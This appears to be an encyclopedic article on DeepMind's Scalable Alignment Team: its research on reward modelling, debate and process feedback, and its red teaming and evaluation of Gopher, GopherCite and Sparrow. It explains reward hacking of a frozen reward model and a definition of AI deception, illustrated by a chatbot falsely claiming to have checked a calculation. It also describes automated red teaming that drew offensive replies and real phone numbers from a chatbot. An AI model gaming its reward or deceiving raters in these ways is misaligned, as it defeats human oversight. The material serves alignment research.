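# The Scalable Alignment team's place within DeepMind's safety organization

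## DeepMind's safety research before the team, from reward modelling to debate

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a British artificial intelligence company, in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, for US$486 million according to TechHQ's *Google appoints DeepMind co-founder to AI team*. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, led a safety research group there from about 2019 to 2023. The group, called the Scalable Alignment Team by 2022, worked on ways to make strong AI systems do what people want even when people cannot easily judge the result. It worked mostly with large language models, including DeepMind's own Gopher.

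Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as its users or designers intend. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it for a particular behaviour using a smaller amount of data. In reinforcement learning, a system, usually called the agent, learns by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting to get higher rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained on people's judgements.

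Jan Leike, who worked at DeepMind before Irving joined, specialised in RLHF. Irving brought a different proposal, debate, from OpenAI.

### Reward modelling

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a number. In a video game, the score can serve as that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what the rule should be and a crude one may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The paper replaced the rule with a reward model that learns from people's choices between short video clips. DeepMind (2017) listed Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg as its contributors to the joint work, and Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown as OpenAI's.

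Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent plays a game or moves a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm pushes it towards whatever the current reward model scores highly.
2. The software picks pairs of clips of this behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible.
3. The reward model changes so that its scores fit all the comparisons collected so far.

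The link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians have long used to rank things from pairwise comparisons. Let rA be the reward that the model predicts for clip A, summed over every step of the clip, and rB the same for clip B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

With rA = 2 and rB = 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. If the person chooses A, the penalty is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, because they make mistakes even when the right choice is obvious. This lowers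 the 0.73 to about 0.71.

The method needed little human time. Contractors read a sentence or two about the task, then took three to five seconds per comparison. Between 30 minutes and five hours of this work was enough for the agent to learn most of the tasks, and the contractors saw less than 1% of what it did. People could also teach a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour, although no ready-made score existed for that task.

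A learned reward only approximates what the person wants. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reproduced an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. Fresh human feedback during training helps, because a person can mark down the exploit when it appears. Leike and colleagues called this exploitation of the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

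Leike and colleagues made reward modelling the centre of a research agenda for DeepMind. It appealed to them because it separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, so researchers can inspect the goal on its own and plug in stronger agents as they arrive. The agenda assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a bare yes-or-no question, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, though Leike and colleagues thought that also asking for an explanation would make judging easier again. They dealt only with one agent and one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an AI should follow.

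### Recursive reward modelling

Some outcomes are too long, too technical or too slow to unfold for an unaided person to judge. For these, Leike and colleagues proposed applying reward modelling recursively. A person trains a first agent on a narrow task with ordinary reward modelling. That agent helps the person evaluate a second agent on a broader task, the second helps evaluate a third, and so on.

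Their example was an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow the characters' development and assess the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing the book, and people can train the assistants by judging their work. With the assistants' help, a person can then train the writing agent with a small amount of feedback.

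The scheme can fail in at least two ways. If the person and the assistants overlook an aspect of the novel, the author agent can do anything with it. A mistake in an early assistant may also grow as later agents learn from evaluations it has distorted. Leike and colleagues left open whether training could reduce such errors. They suggested that if it could, one might argue step by step that the whole chain is aligned, as in a proof by induction.

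### Debate

Irving worked in other fields before safety research. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* lists a Stanford doctorate in computer science, work on physics and geometry at Pixar and other companies, and a project at Google Brain on proving theorems with neural networks. At OpenAI he worked closely with Christiano, who proposed amplification, a method in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to copies of the AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) reported in *AI safety via debate* that they arrived at debate while trying to understand amplification better.

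In debate, two AI agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and both agents can be copies of the same network, which improves by playing against itself as the Go program AlphaZero did.

In a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The full case for either place is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, too large for any person to read. The debate follows a single path through it. If both players are strong, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

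Irving and colleagues supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge who can only check a proposed solution is limited to the class of problems called NP. With two perfect players and enough turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about one number, which the judge can test.

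None of this shows that debate works with people, though its central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is about human judges. The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper involved no humans. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. An honest player and a liar, who both saw the whole image, chose which pixels to reveal. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. After a debate, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. The players also could not misreport a pixel, which made the test easier than judging most arguments.

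The original analysis of debate let the honest player do computation that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and its method for checking long simulations worked only for deterministic systems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) closed this theoretical gap with versions of debate that also cover systems that behave randomly, and in which the honest player can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest player who does exponentially more.

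### What the proposals share, and why both needed language

In both debate and recursive reward modelling, AI helps a person judge AI, and the judgement becomes a reward for training. Irving and colleagues planned to save time in debate by replacing most human judges with reward models of the 2017 kind. Irving (2019), in *Safety at OpenAI*, grouped debate and recursive reward modelling with amplification as closely related schemes. When Vika (2018), in *New safety research agenda*, announced Leike's plan on the AI Alignment Forum, Wei Dai asked whether it was a subset of Christiano's.

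The two schemes differ in how they keep the helper honest. In Leike's scheme, the assistant is trustworthy because people have already trained it on an easier task. In debate, nobody has to trust either agent, since each gains by exposing the other, but the two must be about equally strong and the judge must not be too easy to fool. Leike and colleagues questioned whether debate would work beyond easily checked facts, and whether a person could judge well between debaters with superior powers of persuasion. The schemes still overlap, since the 2018 agenda allowed for assistants that are copies of the main agent and play an adversarial game against it, which is close to debate.

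Neither reward modelling nor debate could go far with Atari games or pixels. An assistant that summarises a plot, for example, has to read and write. Leike and colleagues also wanted people to give feedback in sentences, which convey more information than a choice of the better clip. Irving said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that natural language mattered most for debate because people use it to discuss abstract and moral ideas. But language models were not good enough yet. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Irving recalled that Christiano and Alec Radford had tried RLHF on language at OpenAI in the summer of 2017 and that it had not worked. There was progress after that, but it was slow. In July 2022, on the alignment podcast AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he said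 that he had still not built a full system for long, multi-round debates.

### Experiments on people

While the models were weak, researchers could run experiments with people in their place. Irving and Amanda Askell argued for this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), because if a training scheme depends on human judgement, someone has to measure how good that judgement is, and the skills for that lie outside machine learning. In his slides from April 2019, Irving guessed that debate can align agents much stronger than the judge if the judge is above some threshold, and that otherwise the method gets nowhere or ends in disaster. He thought people were close to the threshold but called this mostly an educated guess. To measure the margin, he suggested paying debaters more for a successful lie than for a successful truth and raising the bonus until honest debaters lost.

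Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who did not know the answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that she found and fixed several flaws before reaching one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the error was. The honest debater could say only that the argument contained an error, and the dishonest one could reply that a real error would be easy to point to. This is a serious objection because it challenges the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Irving said in 2026 that the problem still had no good solution.

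### Irving's arrival and Leike's departure

Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reports that he spent two years there. He was still presenting OpenAI's safety work in slides dated 24 April 2019, so he moved to DeepMind after that, most likely in the middle or second half of 2019. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) confirms that Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, after four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modelling. The two therefore overlapped at DeepMind for less than two years, probably about a year and a half.

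Leike and Irving had worked together before that. Both helped write the 2018 Atari study with the frozen reward model, Leike commented on drafts of the debate paper, and Irving commented on drafts of Leike's agenda.

Irving's leadership roles are clearer than Leike's. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, though he did not say when either was founded. Leike was the first author of the 2018 agenda and the main figure behind it, but MATS's *Jan Leike* describes him at DeepMind as an alignment researcher who prototyped RLHF, and calls him a team leader only in his later jobs.

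No available source reports that Irving's team took over Leike's group, staff or position. A simple handover is less likely because Irving had probably been at DeepMind for more than a year when Leike left, and because he told AXRP that he had begun the work on language and safety with Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI and continued it at DeepMind. Some of Leike's collaborators may still have joined Irving, and a staff list from 2020 or 2021 would show whether they did. There is much better evidence that the team inherited ideas. It could draw on reward models that Leike had helped develop at DeepMind and on a plan for supervising strong AI that Irving had helped write at OpenAI.

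## How alignment, ethics and governance work was divided

In 2022 DeepMind had two teams working on alignment, which Shah and Irving (2022) described for job applicants in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. Rohin Shah led the Alignment Team and Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team (SAT). Both belonged to a part of DeepMind called Technical AGI Safety, and a colleague estimated that together they had about 20 to 25 full-time staff.

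### The two alignment teams

The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. SAT dealt with behaviour that people cannot easily judge, including subtle biases, factual errors and deception. If a model writes a report containing a subtle mistake that neither it nor its readers can detect, the problem falls within SAT's work but not the Alignment Team's, because the model has not knowingly done anything wrong. If the model detects the mistake and hides it, the problem falls within both teams' work.

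Shah and Irving also gave a rough rule for dividing the work: the Alignment Team generates approaches to alignment, and SAT makes them scale.

The teams worked differently as a result. The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once and relied on conceptual arguments to decide whether a technique could plausibly work for much stronger AI. This was fast but gave the researchers less feedback from reality. To start a project, they had to persuade a manager that it would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) and then find enough collaborators. Their projects in 2022 ranged from comparing ways to break down the alignment problem to building tools for understanding how language models work internally.

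SAT had fewer, larger projects and tested its methods on the strongest models available. It therefore wanted software engineers experienced in high-performance computing, whom the Alignment Team was not hiring. It also wanted cognitive scientists to design experiments with people, as Irving and Askell had recommended in 2019.

### SAT's three-part plan

Shah and Irving started from what they considered the default way to build a useful AI agent, which is to pretrain a model on text and then fine-tune it using human judgements. They thought this could go wrong because people judge badly, because the agent's reasoning may be hidden, and because an agent that reasons well in one situation may fail in another. SAT's plan had a part for each problem:

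- **Help the human supervisors.** Experts, peers and the wider public advise the person who judges. The agent explains its behaviour, cites evidence and argues against itself when it is wrong. Debate is one way to do this.
- **Align explanations with the real reasoning.** Researchers either get the agent to reason explicitly or use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to check its explanations.
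- **Red team the model.** Researchers deliberately search for inputs that cause failures which normal use would not reveal.

Shah and Irving thought none of these parts was enough by itself. For example, a model might call a drug safe and cite a clinical trial. The citation helps a supervisor check the answer, but the model may have produced the answer before finding the trial. In that case the explanation is only a rationalisation and reveals little about how the model will assess other drugs.

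Access to the real reasoning would solve that problem, but the full record might fill terabytes even after compression, so the supervisor would still need help finding the important parts. Even with that access and help, the supervisor could miss a failure that occurs once in a million answers, so the plan includes red teaming. The red team also has to recognise failures. If the model gives a plausible but wrong answer about an obscure drug, the red team needs the same help as any other supervisor.

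### The account of March 2023

Victoria Krakovna presented the Alignment Team's strategy at a seminar of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and published the slides with Shah in March 2023. The talk gave the team's view, which DeepMind had not officially endorsed. Krakovna and Shah changed the title because some readers had mistaken the slides for a complete alignment plan.

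They expected AGI to come from larger versions of existing models, fine-tuned with RLHF. They were most worried about two faults that could together produce a system that seeks power against people's wishes. One was specification gaming, in which a system exploits a loophole in the goal it was given, as the Atari agents did with the frozen reward model. The other was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but produces unwanted behaviour elsewhere. For example, an agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level might learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

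Krakovna divided the work on these dangers into components and enablers. Components are the elements of an aligned system, such as debate, feedback on a model's reasoning, and red teaming. Enablers help people detect dangerous properties in a model, for instance by examining its internal reasoning or testing its capabilities. She thought SAT worked mostly on components, while the Alignment Team and a third team, Strategy and Governance, worked mostly on enablers.

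| Team | Leader | Projects listed in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable Alignment | Geoffrey Irving | Sparrow (a chatbot), process-based feedback, red teaming |
| Alignment | Rohin Shah | Capability evaluations (Mary Phuong), mechanistic interpretability (Vladimir Mikulik), goal misgeneralisation (Shah), causal alignment (Tom Everitt), internal outreach (Krakovna) |
| Strategy and Governance | Allan Dafoe | Capability evaluations, institutional engagement and internal outreach, many others |

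This division differs from the one in the 2022 post, under which a promising interpretability method should move from the Alignment Team to SAT when it is ready for large models. Under the later division, the method could stay with the Alignment Team because it is still a way to detect danger, whatever the model's size.

Krakovna's own research was largely about badly specified goals. In 2020 she was first author of a collection of specification gaming examples and of a paper on avoiding side effects by penalising an agent for making possible future tasks harder. With Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, she also entered a contest on eliciting knowledge from a model. In 2023 she led the internal outreach project, which explained alignment to other people at DeepMind. The team had already held a two-hour workshop for more than 100 of them by May 2022.

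### Work that crossed the boundary

In 2022 the Alignment Team was planning to measure the usefulness of process-based feedback on an existing benchmark, but by 2023 process-based feedback was on SAT's list. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), including Irving, reported an experiment of this kind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They gave a 70-billion-parameter language model school mathematics problems and compared training on the final answer with training on the individual steps.

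The two training methods produced similar error rates in final answers, 23.5% after training on outcomes and 22.3% after training on worked solutions written by people. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the other model's. Choosing among many solutions with a reward model trained on human marks for each step reduced the share with a faulty step to 3.5%. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the figures for reasoning are imprecise.

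The move fits the 2022 rule quite well, because the Alignment Team proposed a small test of an idea that later became one of SAT's few large projects. But Uesato's colleagues included Kumar, who had worked with Krakovna, so the two teams may have shared the project from the start.

Mikulik's work is harder to fit into this division. He was the third author of the paper on GopherCite, a model that supports its answers with quotations, which Shah and Irving counted as SAT's work. By March 2023 he led mechanistic interpretability on the Alignment Team. He may have changed teams, or contributed to GopherCite from outside SAT, since Shah and Irving noted that SAT's papers involved extensive collaboration. Interpretability also already involved both teams, because SAT's plan depended on it to check explanations and the Alignment Team was building the tools.

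Capability evaluations appeared under both the Alignment Team and Strategy and Governance, which makes sense if the tests are technical but their results affect decisions about whether to train or release a model. In a recruitment notice for the Long-term Strategy and Governance Team, vishal asked for people with backgrounds in fields such as political science, economics and history, who would recommend norms and institutions for governing advanced AI. Someone who led part of DeepMind's technical AGI safety work commented on the notice that the two sides were building close links so they could design governance and alignment mechanisms together.

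The teams were separate, but people and projects moved easily between them. Shah, replying to an outside overview of alignment research, wrote that one could describe the agendas of particular people on DeepMind's safety teams, but that there was no "unified agenda". SAT hoped to change that, and in DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Machine Learning, Scalable Alignment*, it described itself as working with Alignment, Ethics and Society, and Strategy and Governance on a unified overall strategy.

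### Ethics and Society

DeepMind's ethics group was older than Irving's team. Sean Legassick and Verity Harding launched DeepMind Ethics & Society as a research unit in October 2017. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) set out two aims for the unit: to help the people who build AI act ethically, and to help the public foresee and steer AI's effects.

DeepMind launched its AI ethics unit after criticism of its use of health data. According to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017), the unit had eight staff and planned to triple in size within a year. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) noted that the unit was separate from the AI ethics board Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. The unit's outside advisers included Nick Bostrom,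 a philosopher known for his work on existential risk and superintelligence.

The ethics team was probably still called the "Ethics and Society Team" in 2021. The Social Science Research Council's *William Isaac* uses that name for the team of Isaac, who studies the social effects and governance of new technologies, and SAT used it in its 2022 job advertisement. Some colleagues shortened it to the Ethics Team. MINT's *Iason Gabriel* places Gabriel, a political philosopher, on the "Ethics Research Team", but this refers to a team at Google DeepMind, the company formed by the 2023 merger.

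Ethics and Society almost certainly stood outside Technical AGI Safety. DeepMind (2017) mentioned its established technical safety team and its new ethics unit separately when reviewing the first year it had both. In 2022, Shah and Irving named their own teams as parts of Technical AGI Safety, but discussed Ethics and Society, along with Strategy and Governance, when describing collaboration with the rest of DeepMind.

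### Two joint papers on language models

Ethics and safety researchers worked together on two long papers in 2021. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) considered AI systems that act only by producing text. The six authors included Irving, Mikulik, Gabriel and Laura Weidinger, a researcher on the ethical and social risks of language models. They disagreed with the assumption that a system limited to text could do little damage, which was partly why earlier work on alignment had mostly imagined robots or game-playing agents.

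"Alignment of Language Agents" traces the problems it studies to misspecification, a designer's mistake in telling a system what to do. The mistake may be in the training data, the training process, or the specification of what the system should do in unfamiliar situations. It can lead the system to deceive or manipulate people, produce harmful content, or game its objective.

Their definition of deception came from research on animal signals. An AI system deceives a person if three conditions hold:

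1. The person receives a signal from the system, which may include the system's withholding of information.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system, and that would be appropriate if the signal meant that some claim was true.
3. The claim is false.

Suppose a chatbot that is rewarded for high ratings falsely tells a user that it has checked a calculation. The user gives it a high rating, which would be reasonable if the chatbot had checked. Kenton and colleagues would call this deception, even if the chatbot has no intentions. If the false statement brought the chatbot no benefit, they would call it an error. They made this distinction because designers control what a system is rewarded for, and so may be able to prevent deception even if they cannot prevent every error.

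Their definition of manipulation was broader, covering any response from a person that benefits the system and results from pressure, a faulty mental state, or bypassing the person's rational judgement. They admitted that this could include harmless things such as a joke or a story with a surprising plot. They also found that some existing safety methods were hard to apply to language. For example, Krakovna's penalty for side effects requires a list of possible future tasks, which is easy to write for a simple grid world but not for a conversation.

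*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) was a much wider survey. It described 21 risks in six areas and marked each as already observed or anticipated. Its 23 authors included Irving, Kenton, Gabriel, Isaac and Legassick.

| Area | Risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | A model works less well for speakers of some dialects |
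| Information hazards | 3 | A model reveals private details from its training data |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | A user follows false medical advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | A criminal uses a model to personalise scams |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | A user trusts a chatbot too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Customer service jobs become more monotonous |

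Weidinger and colleagues wanted to break the risks into pieces small enough to work on, but warned against treating each risk in isolation. Methods for reducing toxic language, for instance, had made models perform worse for marginalised groups. They put much of the responsibility on the organisations that build language models, because few outsiders had enough access to test the models. DeepMind published the survey together with its paper on Gopher in December 2021. In the announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) credited the company's language, deep learning, ethics and safety teams.

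Kenton and colleagues selected risks by cause, so their paper covered both current and future systems but left out malicious use, job losses and the unfair distribution of benefits. Weidinger and colleagues included all three. They selected risks mainly by time, leaving out those that depended on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to Kenton and colleagues for some of these.

### One problem or two

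DeepMind's job advertisement *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society* gave the ethics group responsibility for both the short-term and the long-term benefits and risks of the company's projects. That description does not fit a division in which ethics researchers dealt with present harms and safety researchers with future ones.

Gabriel thought the two kinds of harm were closely connected. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that the technical side of alignment and the choice of values affect each other. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), he and Ghazavi discussed biased parole recommendations and superintelligent AI as parts of the same challenge. A biased algorithm is misaligned in their sense because it violates fairness, a value society wants it to respect. They supported technical research on powerful systems but did not want it to overshadow the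 question of which values those systems should follow. They also objected that most of this research dealt with one AI serving one person, as Leike's 2018 agenda had.

Irving's team had a more practical reason to treat present and future harms together. If a human judge misses a subtle bias today, the same weakness could let a much more capable system deceive the judge later. Shah and Irving therefore welcomed applicants mainly interested in the harms in Weidinger's survey, as long as they wanted to remove those harms even where people struggle to detect them.

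The Alignment Team separated alignment from ethics more sharply. It required an explanation of how each new project would reduce existential risk, a test that much useful work on bias or privacy would fail. In a 2023 interview, Shah said getting a model to do good things was perhaps a bit broader than alignment, and he mentioned the people working on ethics, fairness, privacy and disinformation as a separate group. He also said interest in their work was growing at DeepMind, as was interest in alignment.

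The case for a single problem is strongest when a model causes harm by doing something other than what people want. Flawed human feedback can lead to both a prejudiced answer from a 2021 chatbot and a deceptive one from a future system, and better supervision might prevent both. It would do much less about energy use, worse jobs or unequal access, because a model can cause those harms while doing what its designers intended.

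## The team's part in Gopher, Chinchilla and the models built on them

SAT planned to run tests on the strongest models available. DeepMind built two suitable large language models, announcing Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla in March 2022. Irving helped build Gopher. He and his colleagues then used it, and later Chinchilla, to try out red teaming, having models cite evidence, and training on human feedback.

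### Irving's work on Gopher

Gopher has 280 billion parameters, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns. Its developers trained smaller versions to see which abilities improve with size. Gopher beat the best earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and much less with mathematics and logic.

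Irving was one of the Gopher paper's two corresponding authors and its last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. The paper lists him under model design, low-precision training, dialogue, discussion and research advice. Only he and Trevor Cai are listed under low-precision training, which saves memory and time by storing numbers with fewer digits, so he was doing engineering on the model as well as advising. He told AXRP that his work at DeepMind consisted of "scaling up models and then tuning them for safety algorithms".

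The dialogue work produced a chatbot called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. A language model continues the text it receives, so it may respond to a question with something like a blog post. To prevent this, the developers put a prompt before the user's words that described a polite assistant and gave a sample conversation, and Gopher continued in that style. They also tried fine-tuning Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue (a token is a word or part of one). To their surprise, people who compared the two versions liked them equally. The prompted chatbot was still unreliable. It named the wrong winner of the 2021 women's US Open and, when asked, said it had no uncertainty about its answers.

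### The safety argument in the Gopher paper

Gopher's developers wrote that language models were a powerful tool for making AI safe, and that this was a central motivation for their work. Their reasoning was close to Irving's 2019 case for using language in debate, but they added that an AI system must be able to explain itself. Irving is listed first in the credits for the discussion section, so this part of the paper was probably largely his. The developers also had other motives, and their abstract begins with the goal of intelligent communication systems.

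They also argued that developers should deal with many harms after pretraining, for example by fine-tuning the model, monitoring it or releasing it in stages. Pretraining is so expensive that developers do it rarely, so a mistake made there takes a long time to correct. The right behaviour also depends on the application, since a chatbot should avoid insults but a translation program may have to translate them. One model may also have to both write and judge text, and it will judge toxic text badly if it has never seen any. The exceptions were leaks of private information and poor performance in some languages and social groups, which they thought developers could tackle during pretraining.

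This argument gives a large role to methods like SAT's, since RLHF and red teaming both come after pretraining. The developers admitted an important objection. Whether anyone can fix a particular harm later is an empirical question, and if nobody can, the mistake remains until they train the next model.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed for training is

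compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more.

Earlier research had favoured size. It suggested that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow about equally, which means by a factor of about 3.2 each. One of their methods was to fit a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

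loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / parameters^0.34 + 410.7 / tokens^0.28

The formula's first term is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on too little text. For Gopher, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25, so more text could have helped it far more than more parameters. For Chinchilla, they are about 0.08 and 0.16, a lower total than Gopher's.

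| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Estimated compute (operations) | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Loss predicted by the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Irving's role | Last author | Thanked for comments on the manuscript |

The estimate is rough, and Hoffmann and colleagues treated the compute budgets of Gopher and Chinchilla as equal. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task with a quarter of the parameters, so it also needed less compute to fine-tune and run, but its output was no less toxic. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two models to compare at full scale, so their evidence was weaker for large models than for small ones.

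The Chinchilla result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers now often exceed it on purpose. As the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and a small model trained on much more text is cheaper to run.

The credits suggest that Irving's team used Chinchilla but did not make it. The Chinchilla paper does not list Irving or anyone else who wrote the paper on GopherCite, the team's question-answering system, although eight of GopherCite's eleven authors appear in Gopher's list of contributions. A member of the team could still have been involved without being listed as an author. Irving also contributed indirectly, because Chinchilla kept Gopher's architecture and most of its training setup.

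### One Gopher attacking another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used Gopher to look for faults in Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. Irving supervised the project. The method had three steps:

1. An attacking copy of Gopher writes questions. In the simplest version, the researchers gave it only the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and the number 1, and it continued the list.
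2. The chatbot answers each question.
3. A smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned to recognise offensive language, flags the bad answers.

Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for provoking such replies, and the rate rose above 40%. But the attacker was mostly exploiting one weakness, as 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", usually to ask what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. When the researchers increased the penalty for departing from its earlier style, the attacker wrote questions about as varied and difficult as those of paid human attackers.

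The method also found faults unrelated to insults. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated 13 consecutive words from its training data. Another 100,000 questions asked for phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. Some of the numbers belonged to real people. Perez and colleagues suggested blocking any number that is rare in the training data. This would repair the problem after pretraining but leave the private information inside the model, which shows why Gopher's developers made an exception for privacy.

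The results depend on the classifier in the third step, which can miss failures. Irving told AXRP that researchers can set it to over-report and have people check what it flags. This works well for insults, but less well for subtle factual errors.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of Gopher trained to give a quotation with every answer to make its answers easier to check. Irving helped design the training, wrote a prototype of the software that keeps the quotations exact, and supervised the project with Nat McAleese.

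The system sends a question to Google Search and passes the resulting pages to the model, which writes an answer and then a quotation. The software restricts the quotation to text that appears word for word in the source. The model generates up to 64 attempts, and a reward model trained on people's comparisons of about 33,000 pairs of answers picks the best. If the best attempt scores below a threshold, the system can reply "I don't know".

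Raters counted an answer as good if it was a plausible reply and the quotation was enough to convince them that it was true.

| Type of question | Good answers when attempting every question | Good answers when declining 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 80% | Over 90% |
| Requests for an explanation | 67% | Over 80% |

Answers and evidence chosen by people scored 83.5% on the short questions. The tests had only 115 short questions and 121 requests for an explanation, so the figures for attempting every question are uncertain by six or seven percentage points.

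An answer can be well supported and still be false. Menick and colleagues also tested the system on questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. For example, the system answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan as evidence. A true answer would have been hard to support, because few web pages deny that the drink gives you wings.

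GopherCite also did little for the second part of SAT's plan, which was to align a model's explanations with its real reasoning. The model writes the answer before it chooses the quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer. They saw the system as one tool among several. A second AI could search for evidence against the answer, as in debate, and expose a misleading quotation. Irving told AXRP that quotations also help debate, because a debate has to end in facts that the judge can check, and the judge can check many more facts by looking at a source.

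### Sparrow

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) combined these methods in Sparrow, a chatbot based on Chinchilla that could search the web and show its evidence. Its 23 rules included bans on threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings.

Human raters had two tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies. In the other, they received one of the rules, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether they had succeeded. Glaese and colleagues trained separate reward models on the two kinds of data and used both in reinforcement learning. Because raters were asked about one rule at a time, the researchers could tell what had gone wrong, which they could not have learned by asking only whether a reply was safe.

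Raters trying to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, the answer was plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Raters also preferred Sparrow to Chinchilla given only a prompt. But they sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and the training could make some biases worse. Each rule applies to one reply at a time, so the rules can miss a bias that appears only across many replies, such as making almost every nurse a woman.

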